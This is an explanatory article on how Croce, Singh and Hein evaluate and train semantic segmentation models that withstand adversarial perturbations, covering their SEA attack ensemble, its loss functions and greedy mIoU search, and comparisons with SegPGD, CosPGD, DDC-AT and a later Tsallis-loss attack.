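# Croce, Singh and Hein on testing and training robust semantic segmentation models

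## What robustness means for a model that labels every pixel

Semantic segmentation is the computer-vision task of assigning one class, such as "bird", "road" or "background", to every pixel of an image. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but a deliberate change in the colours, too small to see, can make a network mislabel almost the whole image. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) give an example in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. A normally trained network mislabelled 99.18% of the pixels in a randomly chosen street scene after an attack that changed no colour value by more than 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

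Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and they call a model robust if its labels stay accurate under the worst perturbation of a given size. Measuring robustness therefore requires finding the worst perturbation, or something close to it, and training a robust model is a separate problem. Croce, Singh and Hein address both in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, presented at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV). They measure robustness with SEA (Segmentation Ensemble Attack), a set of three attacks, and propose PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Adversarial Training) to train robust models with less computation.

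### How a segmentation model works, and how to score it

Most segmentation models have two parts, a backbone that extracts features from the image and a decoder that turns those features into pixel labels. The backbone usually begins as an image classifier, a network trained to assign one label to a whole photograph, typically on the large ImageNet dataset. For an image $x$ of $w \times h$ pixels and $K$ possible classes, the model $f$ returns $K$ scores per pixel, and the predicted label for pixel $(i,j)$ is the class with the highest score, $m_{ij} = \arg\max_k f(x)_{ijk}$.

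The simplest measure of success is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that get the right class. It can mislead when one class fills most of the picture. Take an image with 900 background pixels and 100 bird pixels, and a model that labels 810 of the background pixels and 50 of the bird pixels correctly and swaps the rest:

| | labelled background | labelled bird |
|---|---|---|
| 900 background pixels | 810 | 90 |
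| 100 bird pixels | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%, although the model missed half the bird. Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter. For each class, it divides the number of correctly labeled pixels by the number that either belong to the class or received its label. This gives 810 / (810 + 90 + 50) = 0.853 for background and 50 / (50 + 50 + 90) = 0.263 for bird. The mean over classes, mIoU, is 0.558. A model that labeled every pixel background would have a higher accuracy on this image, 90%, but a lower mIoU, 0.45.

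Benchmarks normally pool the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, so large objects dominate. Suppose a second image has 900 bird pixels and 100 background pixels, and the model labels them all correctly. Pooled over both images, the bird's IoU is 950 / 1,090, or 0.872. Averaging the bird's IoU from each image gives 0.632. Image-wise mIoU (NmIoU) averages over images like this, so small objects count for more.

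Pooling also makes mIoU harder to attack. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation*, the first version of their paper, noted that a true attack on mIoU would have to optimise the changes to all test images together, which is not practical. Pixel accuracy splits into a separate problem for each image, so they developed their first attacks around accuracy and reported mIoU alongside it. An attack that makes the model misclassify every pixel reduces both to zero.

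Croce and colleagues tested on PASCAL VOC, which has 21 classes including background, and the harder ADE20K, which has 151 including background. Many segmentation papers leave background pixels out of both the training loss and the score. Croce and colleagues kept them in because a real attacker can alter the background as easily as anything else. Training with a background class barely changed performance on ADE20K's 150 object classes, where undefended models reached 80.2% accuracy with it and 80.4% without it, and an mIoU of 43.8% either way.

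### The attacker's budget and tools

"Worst perturbation of a given size" needs a definition of size. The one in most of this literature is the ℓ∞ threat model: the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image and may change any colour value of any pixel, but none by more than the attack radius $\epsilon$. Written out for segmentation, the attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{w h}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{ijk} = y_{ij}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_n |\delta_n| \le \epsilon,$$

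where $y_{ij}$ is the true label, the sum counts the pixels still labelled correctly, and $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, each red, green and blue value may move by up to 8 steps out of 255. The attacker has full access to the network and its gradients (a "white-box" attack).

"Invisible" is slightly inaccurate for perturbations at the larger radii. Halmosi and Jelasity put the limit of visibility at about 0.015, just under 4/255, and much of the work on segmentation uses 8/255. The threat model assumes only that a person would still label the picture the same way.

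A count of correct pixels moves in jumps and has no useful gradient, so attackers maximise a smooth substitute. The usual one is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over all pixels. The standard optimiser is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, helped to establish for both attack and defence. Each iteration computes

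$$x_{t+1} = P\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

The gradient shows which way to move each colour value to raise the loss $L$. The attack shifts every value by a step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $P$ clips the result to within $\epsilon$ of the original image.

The result depends heavily on the step size $\alpha$, and a bad choice can make a fragile model look robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of iterations. APGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled at an unchanged step size, APGD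 halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. This lets it explore with large steps early on and refine the attack with smaller ones later.

Each step of adversarial training attacks the current images using the current weights, then updates the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. The objective is to find weights $\theta$ that minimise the expected value of $\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$. With an attack of $k$ steps, training takes about $k+1$ times as long. Researchers accept the extra time because better attacks have broken most other defences.

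### Why a weak attack misleads, and more so for pixels

No attack can prove that a model is robust. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain for classifiers in *RobustBench*, computing the exact accuracy under the worst perturbation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so researchers run an attack and report the accuracy that remains. That figure is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, so a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is.

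Segmentation models are harder to attack well than classifiers. An attack on a classifier has to change only one decision and can stop once it does. A segmentation model makes 262,144 decisions for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and the attacker wants a single perturbation to make all of them wrong. A change that pushes one pixel towards an error may push its neighbour back towards the right label.

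Cross-entropy creates a further problem because it has no upper bound. If a pixel is already misclassified, with a probability of 0.01 on the correct class, lowering that probability to 0.0001 raises the loss by 4.6 but doesn't help the attacker. Flipping a correctly classified pixel in a two-class problem, by lowering the correct class from 0.6 to 0.4, raises the loss by only 0.4. An attack that maximizes the total loss can therefore keep working on pixels that are already misclassified instead of flipping new ones. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, observed this on an adversarially trained network, where the wrongly labelled pixels dominated the loss during the attack.

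Segmentation attacks need many iterations, because short tests can make a model look far more robust than it is. Gu and colleagues trained a network with 3-step PGD on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with 19 classes. Its mIoU was 28.79% under 10 iterations of PGD, but only 3.95% under 100 iterations of the same attack at the same radius.

### The field before SEA

Image classification had already faced this problem. By 2020, later attacks had broken so many published defences that nobody could tell good ideas from bad without an independent test. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. They tested 49 deterministic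 classifiers from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

One of those classifiers shows why an ensemble of attacks is useful. Its designers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy but zero under APGD with the other loss, so the first attack alone would have made the defence look highly robust.

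RobustBench, which Croce and Hein built with colleagues at EPFL and Princeton, is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to evaluate models. It also accepts stronger attack results from others. By 2021 it held more than 120 evaluations and a library of more than 80 downloadable robust models. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

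Segmentation had nothing comparable. The early ℓ∞ attacks, from 2017 and 2018, mostly reused the classifier methods with cross-entropy as the loss. *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020; published at ICCV 2021) introduced DDC-AT, the first serious attempt at adversarial training for the task. The method treats pixels differently depending on how easily an attack flips their labels. During training, a main branch of the network handles all attacked pixels and the clean pixels whose labels are stable, while an auxiliary branch handles the clean pixels that the attack does flip. A mask branch learns to sort them. As training goes on, the unstable pixels become stable and move to the main branch. The finished model keeps only that branch, so it needs no extra computation to run.

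On PASCAL VOC, with the PSPNet architecture, DDC-AT's reported mIoU was 33.8% under a 6-step attack at a radius of about 8/255, compared with 5.4% for an undefended model and 27.9% for ordinary adversarial training. On clean images DDC-AT lost less than a point, scoring 76.0% against 76.9%. Xu and colleagues also tried longer attacks, of up to 20 iterations, and took the small further change as a sign that the results had converged, but stronger attacks later broke the model's defense.

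To avoid wasting effort on pixels that are already misclassified, SegPGD gives most of the weight to still-correct pixels early in the attack and evens out the weights towards the end. Gu and colleagues then used it in adversarial training. Their SegPGD-AT, with 7 attack steps per training step, reached 74.45% mIoU on clean VOC images, 19.23% under 100 iterations of PGD and 17.03% under 100 iterations of SegPGD. This claim was more modest than the one for DDC-AT and better tested. However, training with SegPGD instead of plain PGD made little difference, since the same network trained with plain PGD kept 16.20% under the SegPGD test, less than a point lower.

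Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the hard split between right and wrong pixels with a smooth weight based on how closely the prediction matches the true label. They reported that their attack beat SegPGD by a significant margin. By early 2023 the field had two specialised attacks, each tested mainly against its predecessors, and a couple of defences whose claimed robustness depended on which attack their designers had chosen to run.

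Croce, Singh and Hein came to segmentation from work on classifiers, and SEA is an attempt to do for segmentation what AutoAttack did for classification. They first presented the work in 2023, at the second ICML Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, under the title *Robust Semantic Segmentation: Strong Adversarial Attacks and Fast Training of Robust Models*. All three were then at the University of Tübingen; Croce's affiliation on the ECCV paper is EPFL in Lausanne. The ECCV version has a new title and adds an attack that targets mIoU directly. In that version, they acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety; the compute cluster of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; the German Research Foundation; and a Max Planck research school.

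## How the SEA attack works

SEA attacks every image three times with APGD, for 300 iterations each, and keeps the worst result. The three runs differ only in the loss they maximise. Croce and colleagues designed these losses to replace cross-entropy, which works well against classifiers but directs much of a segmentation attack at pixels the model already labels wrongly.

### Why cross-entropy fails

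An attack changes the image according to the gradient of the total loss. Write $u_{ak}$ for the score that the model gives to class $k$ at pixel $a$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image $x$ is

$$\nabla_x \sum_a L(u_a, y_a) = \sum_a \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ak}}\, \nabla_x u_{ak}.$$

The factor $\partial L / \partial u_{ak}$ determines how strongly pixel $a$ influences the update. For cross-entropy, its value for the true class is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to that class, so the pixel's influence grows as the model becomes more wrong. Croce and colleagues prove the same for the gradient over all $K$ class scores. Its squared length lies between $\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2$ and $(1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$, and both bounds rise as $p_y$ falls.

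The table compares the size of the pull on the true-class score under cross-entropy and under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the first of SEA's losses:

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (clearly wrong) | 0.99 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 (near the boundary) | 0.50 | 0.137 |
| 0.9 (clearly right) | 0.10 | 0.034 |

Under cross-entropy, the clearly misclassified pixel contributes ten times as much to the gradient as the clearly correct one, although only the correct one still needs to be flipped. APGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so where the two kinds of pixel require opposite changes to a colour value, the misclassified pixels tend to determine the direction.

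### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions $q_1$ and $q_2$ with midpoint $m = (q_1+q_2)/2$, it is

$$D_{JS}(q_1 \,\|\, q_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_{KL}(q_1 \,\|\, m) + D_{KL}(q_2 \,\|\, m)\big),$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard but one-sided measure of the same thing. SEA compares the model's predicted probabilities with the correct answer, a distribution that puts all its weight on the true class. The formula then depends only on $p_y$:

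$$L_{JS} = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_y \log p_y - (1+p_y)\log(1+p_y)\big].$$

This loss is 0 when the model is certain of the right class and can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, so no single pixel can dominate the total. Its derivative with respect to the true-class score is

$$\frac{\partial L_{JS}}{\partial u_y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_y (1-p_y) \log\frac{p_y}{1+p_y},$$

which shrinks to zero as $p_y$ does. Lowering an already wrong pixel from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises cross-entropy by 4.6, but raises this loss by only 0.03. Flipping a two-class pixel from 0.6 to 0.4 raises it by 0.11, so the useful change now counts about four times as much as the useless one.

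A pixel influences the attack most when $p_y$ is about a third, and only weakly when $p_y$ is near 0 or 1. A pixel that the model labels correctly with 90% confidence has little more influence than one it gets badly wrong. The loss therefore concentrates the attack on pixels near the decision boundary, whether the model labels them correctly or not.

### Masked cross-entropy, and the rival weightings

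The second loss keeps cross-entropy but drops every pixel that is already wrong:

$$L_{MCE} = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big] \cdot (-\log p_y).$$

With the mask, a later step may turn a dropped pixel back to its correct label. The pixel then re-enters the loss, and the attack can oscillate. The mask also causes trouble for APGD, which uses the loss to decide when to halve its step size. Each pixel that flips to a wrong label leaves the sum, so the masked loss can fall while the attack is succeeding. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when computing the gradient.

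Gu and colleagues had considered the same mask for SegPGD and rejected it, because wrong pixels became correct again after a few iterations. They chose a weighting that changes over the run instead. At iteration $t$ of $T$, their loss for a pixel is

$$L_{SegPGD} = \big((1-\lambda(t))\,\mathbb{1}[\text{right}] + \lambda(t)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{wrong}]\big)\cdot(-\log p_y), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

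At the first iteration, correctly classified pixels have weight 1 and misclassified pixels have weight 0. The weights change linearly, reaching about 0.75 and 0.25 halfway through. By the end they are almost equal, so the loss is nearly equivalent to plain cross-entropy. Logarithmic and exponential schedules worked about as well.

These weights multiply a gradient that is already larger for misclassified pixels, so they correct the imbalance only briefly. The clearly misclassified pixel in the table has a larger weighted gradient than the clearly correct one after less than a fifth of the iterations. Halfway through the run, the values are about 0.25 and 0.075.

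CosPGD uses a continuous weight, the cosine similarity between the prediction and the correct answer:

$$L_{CosPGD} = \frac{\psi(u)_y}{\|\psi(u)\|_2} \cdot (-\log p_y),$$

where $\psi$ normalises the scores. Agnihotri and colleagues use the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities. In a two-class problem this gives weights of 0.01, 0.71 and 0.99 at true-class probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. Croce and colleagues write the formula with a sigmoid, which squashes each score separately. That can make a large difference. If the true class has a score of 0 and the other class a score of 5, the softmax weight is 0.007 and the sigmoid weight is 0.45, so the sigmoid version still spends a good deal of the attack on a pixel that is already wrong.

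The argument for smooth weights is that the gradient jumps if a pixel's weight changes abruptly when its prediction switches between right and wrong. On an undefended network, Agnihotri and colleagues found that the change in the gradient from one iteration to the next grew over the run with SegPGD but stayed steady with CosPGD. Yet masked cross-entropy, which switches even more abruptly than SegPGD, was one of the strongest single attacks.

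Croce and colleagues explain this with a conjecture. At a large radius, the attack can push misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that few become correct again when the loss ignores them. The mask then helps by focusing the attack on the pixels that are still correct. At a small radius, many pixels sit close to the boundary on either side, and a loss that balances all of them works better.

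### An attack on mIoU

The Jensen-Shannon and masked cross-entropy losses both target pixel accuracy. Attacking mIoU directly would require optimising over all the test images together, so Croce and colleagues attack an upper bound on mIoU that can be optimised one image at a time.

For class $s$, let $N_s$ be its total number of pixels, $TP_s$ the number of those that the model labels correctly, and $FP_s$ the number of other pixels that it wrongly labels $s$. Leaving $FP_s$ out of the denominator can only make the fraction larger:

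$$IoU_s = \frac{TP_s}{N_s + FP_s} \le \frac{TP_s}{N_s}.$$

The last fraction is the accuracy on that class. Averaging over the $K$ classes and splitting the correct pixels by image $i$ gives

$$mIoU \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s} \frac{TP_s}{N_s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \sum_s \frac{TP_{si}}{N_s}.$$

So mIoU is at most the class-balanced accuracy, and each image adds its own separate share to that total. A correct pixel of class $s$ counts for $1/N_s$, whichever image it is in. This leads directly to the third loss, balanced masked cross-entropy:

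$$L_{MCE\text{-}Bal} = \frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big]\cdot(-\log p_y).$$

The pixel counts $N_y$ come from the training set, so the attack uses no information about the test set as a whole.

In the earlier image with 900 background and 100 bird pixels, the model labels 810 and 50 correctly. Its accuracy is 0.90 on background and 0.50 on bird, so the class-balanced accuracy is 0.70, while the mIoU is 0.558. A bird pixel has a weight of 1/100 and a background pixel 1/900, so flipping a bird pixel lowers the bound nine times as much as flipping a background pixel.

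The bound exaggerates the difference, however. Flipping one correct bird pixel lowers the actual mIoU by 0.0031, and flipping one correct background pixel lowers it by 0.0012, so the true ratio is about 2.5. The bound leaves out the false positive that mislabelling background as bird adds to the bird class, which reduces the bird's IoU too. If the bound reaches zero, so does mIoU, but reducing the bound to a value above zero does not guarantee a lower mIoU.

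### Shrinking the radius

In early experiments, Croce and colleagues found that APGD sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss. Enlarging the radius eventually reduced accuracy to zero, so the gradients contained useful information and the problem was the search. Their solution comes from an earlier attack by Croce and Hein on classifiers under a different threat model, the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all changes. The attack starts with a larger radius than allowed and then reduces it.

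Of the 300 iterations, the first 90 use a radius of $2\epsilon$, the next 90 use $1.5\epsilon$ and the last 120 use $\epsilon$. For a target of 8/255, the radii are 16/255, 12/255 and 8/255. Each time the radius shrinks, the attack takes the best image so far and clips any colour value that exceeds the new limit. The final image is always within the target radius, but the last stage starts from a point that a search confined to that radius might not have reached.

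Croce and colleagues compared three schemes, each with a budget of 300 iterations, on a robust PASCAL VOC model at 8/255 and 12/255: one run at a constant radius, three restarts of 100 iterations each, and one run with the shrinking radius. The shrinking radius gave the lowest accuracy in almost every case and the lowest mIoU in every case. Its advantage in reducing accuracy was largest at 12/255. It also lowered the worst case over all three losses, so it remains useful within the ensemble.

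The choice of APGD over plain PGD mattered less. In the 2023 version, Croce and colleagues ran the SegPGD and CosPGD losses with both optimisers for 100 iterations. With the SegPGD loss, switching to APGD reduced accuracy from 26.2% to 20.7% at 16/255 but made almost no difference at 4/255. At 8/255 it reduced accuracy slightly, from 74.6% to 74.2%, but made the attack weaker on mIoU, which rose from 39.4% to 41.3%.

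### Taking the worst case

After the three runs, SEA has three attacked versions of every image. It can easily find the worst case for pixel accuracy by picking the version of each image with the fewest correctly classified pixels.

For mIoU, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others, because replacing a version changes both the numerator and the denominator of the pooled fractions. The 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC allow $3^{1449}$ combinations, far too many to try. SEA uses a greedy search instead:

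1. Compute the test-set mIoU for each of the three attacks and start with the attack that gives the lowest, using its version of every image.
2. Shuffle the images. For each one, check whether swapping in another attack's version would lower the mIoU of the whole set, and if so make the swap.
3. Repeat the second step until a full round brings no improvement.

The search typically ends after 5 to 10 rounds. It needs only the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives for each image and attack, so it adds almost nothing to the running time. The result is a local optimum, so another combination of the same attacked images could give a lower mIoU.

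### What each part contributes

Croce and colleagues ran each loss alone and each pair of losses on a robust PASCAL VOC model with a UPerNet decoder and a small ConvNeXt backbone. They trained the model with PIR-AT. The last row of the table gives the 2023 SEA results for a model with the same architecture, training scheme and clean scores. Each cell shows accuracy, then mIoU, after the attack, in per cent. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

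| Losses | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon (JS) | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy (MCE) | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Balanced MCE | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.5 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| MCE + balanced MCE | 88.8 / 65.1 | 73.2 / 35.1 | 31.6 / 5.6 |
| MCE + JS | 88.6 / 64.9 | 72.2 / 35.2 | 29.4 / 6.0 |
| JS + balanced MCE | 88.8 / 64.9 | 73.0 / 34.7 | 32.6 / 5.6 |
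| All three (SEA) | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |
| SEA, 2023 version | 88.3 / 63.8 | 71.2 / 37.0 | 27.4 / 8.1 |

The results for single losses fit the conjecture about radius. Against accuracy, Jensen-Shannon is the best attack at 4/255, is level with masked cross-entropy at 8/255, and trails it by 7 points at 12/255. Balanced masked cross-entropy is the weakest of the three against accuracy at 4/255 and 8/255, but it lowers mIoU the most at 8/255 and 12/255. At 4/255 it is also the weakest against mIoU, although on ADE20K it was the best single attack on mIoU even at that radius.

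Combining attacks matters most for mIoU. At 8/255, masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon each leave the model with over 40% mIoU, but choosing between them for each image lowers it to 35.2%. Adding the balanced loss, which is designed for mIoU, lowers it by only another 0.6 points. On this model, most of SEA's advantage over its best single attack on mIoU therefore comes from the selection.

Croce and colleagues tried attacks of 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 iterations on the same model. The attacks grew much stronger up to 300 iterations, but going to 500 lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 points at both 8/255 and 12/255. This shows that these particular attacks have converged, and a different kind of attack could still do better. Random starting points also matter little, as accuracy and mIoU under SEA had standard deviations of at most 0.4 points over three random seeds. However,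 that is as large as some of the gaps between the pairs in the table.

### From four losses to three

The 2023 version of SEA used four losses: Jensen-Shannon, masked cross-entropy, the SegPGD loss (which Croce and colleagues called balanced cross-entropy), and a masked spherical loss, $-\mathbb{1}[\arg\max_k u_k = y]\cdot u_y/\|u\|_2$. The SegPGD loss balances right against wrong pixels, not class sizes. The spherical loss lowers the true-class score relative to the length of the whole score vector, which puts all pixels on a common scale. For each image, the 2023 version picked the attacked version with the lowest accuracy, then computed mIoU from those images without searching over mIoU.

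The ECCV version of SEA dropped the SegPGD and spherical losses and added balanced masked cross-entropy and the greedy search. In the table, the newer version lowers mIoU much further at 8/255 and 12/255, but it is slightly weaker on accuracy, which is 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than under the older version. At 4/255 the older version is stronger on both measures. Dropping the spherical loss is one likely reason for the higher accuracy. In a 2023 ablation, that loss was never the best single attack, but removing it from the four raised accuracy at 12/255 from 27.3% to 29.4%.

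Both versions rely entirely on gradients and have no equivalent of AutoAttack's random search. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA could therefore overestimate the robustness of defences that merely hide their gradients, though they consider this unlikely to affect models made robust by adversarial training.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) independently tested each of the four older losses at 8/255 on Cityscapes models, alongside six other attacks. On a model that they trained with PGD, using only attacked images, image-wise mIoU was 17.2% under Jensen-Shannon, 17.7% under the SegPGD loss, 18.1% under masked cross-entropy and 21.0% under the spherical loss. All ten attacks together reduced it to 15.9%.

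On a similar model trained with SegPGD, the four ranked in the same order, with Jensen-Shannon best at 25.1%. But plain cross-entropy, which Halmosi and colleagues optimised with PAdam, beat them all, leaving 23.1% after only 200 iterations. PAdam is a projected version of Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. On this model, changing the optimiser more than made up for the flaw in cross-entropy's gradient.

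## How far earlier robustness claims were overestimated, and how strong SEA is

Croce and colleagues compared SEA with SegPGD and CosPGD on six models, attacking each at three radii. They had trained five of the models themselves, one without any defence, one with a low-compute form of adversarial training that gave it almost no robustness, and three with PIR-AT. The sixth was DDC-AT. Each individual attack ran for 300 iterations, so SEA, which combines three, used 900 in all. SEA left the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in all 18 cases. It also left the lowest mIoU in 17 of them, and in the other SegPGD's was 0.1 points lower.

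The table gives accuracy, then mIoU, for three of the models, all on PASCAL VOC:

| Model | Radius | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.25/255 | 76.6 / 48.0 | 74.0 / 43.7 | 70.0 / 36.9 |
| Undefended | 0.5/255 | 46.9 / 24.0 | 43.0 / 18.6 | 31.1 / 8.6 |
| Undefended | 1/255 | 17.2 / 8.1 | 12.9 / 4.2 | 4.9 / 0.6 |
| DDC-AT | 2/255 | 7.1 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 2.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| DDC-AT | 8/255 | 4.5 / 3.2 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
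| PIR-AT | 4/255 | 89.0 / 65.6 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 88.6 / 64.9 |
| PIR-AT | 8/255 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| PIR-AT | 12/255 | 56.6 / 26.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

How much a weak attack overestimates robustness depends on the radius. SEA, CosPGD and SegPGD agree to within half a point of accuracy on the PIR-AT model at 4/255, the radius used to train it. At 12/255 the model is failing, but it still seems to label more than half the pixels correctly under CosPGD, compared with little more than a quarter under SEA. SEA lowers accuracy by 28.5 points more than CosPGD at this radius and 17.2 more than SegPGD, the largest gaps in the comparison. On the undefended model, SEA's lead over SegPGD grows from 4 points to 12 as the radius doubles, then falls to 8 because there is little accuracy left to remove.

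### The collapse of DDC-AT

SEA reduces DDC-AT's mIoU to 0.1% at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and to zero at about 8/255, where the reported figure was 33.8%. Halmosi and colleagues independently re-tested DDC-AT and also found an mIoU of about zero under attack.

SEA gets a little too much credit for showing that earlier robustness claims were overestimated. Croce and colleagues write that SegPGD still indicates robustness at 2/255, but in their own results it leaves DDC-AT with 3.9% accuracy and 2.2% mIoU, which few people would call robust. At 8/255, 300 iterations of SegPGD leave 1.3% mIoU. Most of the original claim therefore fails under an existing attack that is run for long enough.

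DDC-AT gives some protection at very small radii. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked it on PASCAL VOC. At 0.5/255, DDC-AT kept 27.7% accuracy under masked cross-entropy, compared with 4.2% for an undefended network of the same architecture. At 1/255 it kept 2.4%. The protection thus covers changes of less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale, which an 8-bit image file can't record.

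DDC-AT is also the only published defence among the six models. Croce and colleagues separately tested the ordinary adversarially trained network from the same paper by Xu and colleagues, and it too had zero accuracy at 4/255. They could not test SegPGD-AT because Gu and colleagues had not released it. The direct evidence that earlier claims were too high therefore covers only two networks, both from one paper, but it is overwhelming for those two.

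### Was the comparison fair?

Croce and colleagues had no public code for SegPGD or CosPGD, so they re-implemented both, with some advice from CosPGD's designers. They ran these two attacks with plain PGD and a fixed step size, but ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking radius. They chose the step sizes for 4/255 and 8/255 with a small grid search and extrapolated the rest, including the one for 12/255, where SEA's lead is largest. At a radius of 0.25/255, or about 0.00098, the step size was 0.0008, so a single step covered most of the distance from the original colour to the limit and left the attack almost no room to refine its result.

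CosPGD may have had a further handicap, the sigmoid that Croce and colleagues used in place of the softmax chosen by Agnihotri and colleagues.

Matyasko and colleagues provide a cleaner test. They gave every loss the same optimiser, APGD with the shrinking radius, and the same 300 iterations from one random start. Their targets included the PIR-AT model from the table above, so the two sets of results can stand side by side (accuracy, then mIoU):

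| Loss | 8/255, original | 8/255, re-run | 12/255, original | 12/255, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | – | 77.2 / 45.8 | – | 53.1 / 23.2 |
| CosPGD | 77.8 / 47.3 | 73.1 / 40.1 | 56.6 / 26.4 | 34.6 / 12.6 |
| SegPGD | 74.2 / 41.4 | 73.0 / 39.1 | 45.3 / 15.8 | 35.9 / 11.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 73.9 / 41.3 | 74.0 / 41.5 | 38.6 / 15.1 | 38.4 / 15.2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0 / 40.6 | 73.8 / 40.4 | 31.5 / 10.3 | 31.5 / 10.1 |
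| SEA | 71.7 / 34.6 | – | 28.1 / 5.5 | – |

The results for SEA's own two losses match to within 0.2 points, a good independent replication that suggests the changes in the other rows are real. With the better optimiser, SegPGD removes another 9.4 points of accuracy at 12/255, more than half of SEA's original lead over it. CosPGD removes another 22 points, about three quarters of SEA's lead, although a switch from sigmoid to softmax could explain part of that.

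The re-run does not separate APGD from the shrinking radius, though the earlier tests of each suggest that both helped at 12/255.

 

The choice of loss still matters. Plain cross-entropy, even with the better optimiser, leaves the model with 53.1% accuracy at 12/255, so the argument against using it still holds. The claim that SEA's losses beat the earlier specialised ones is less well supported. Both papers report attacks on three PIR-AT models at three radii each. In the original comparison, neither SegPGD nor CosPGD gave the lowest accuracy outright in any of the nine cases. In the re-run, excluding the new Tsallis attack, SegPGD or CosPGD did so in five cases and masked cross-entropy in two.

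### One loss with an adjustable focus

Matyasko and colleagues built their own attack on the Tsallis cross-entropy, which has a parameter $q$:

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}.$$

As $q$ approaches 1 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at $q = 0$ it is simply $1 - p_y$. For any $q$ below 1 the loss never exceeds $1/(1-q)$, so no pixel can dominate the total. The size of its pull on the true-class score is

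$$p_y^{\,1-q}\,(1-p_y),$$

which is the pull of cross-entropy multiplied by $p_y^{\,1-q}$. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $p_y = (1-q)/(2-q)$. The attack therefore concentrates on pixels with a true-class probability of about 0.33 at $q = 0.5$, 0.5 at $q = 0$ and 0.75 at $q = -2$. A clearly wrong pixel, with a probability of 0.01, has a pull of 0.99 under cross-entropy, 0.0099 at $q = 0$ and about one millionth at $q = -2$.

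The best value of $q$ varied. Against the PIR-AT model on PASCAL VOC, $q = 0.5$ gave the lowest accuracy at a radius of 4/255, $q = 0$ at 8/255 and $q = -1$ at 12/255. This fits the conjecture by Croce and colleagues that focusing on the pixels that are still correctly classified works better at larger radii.

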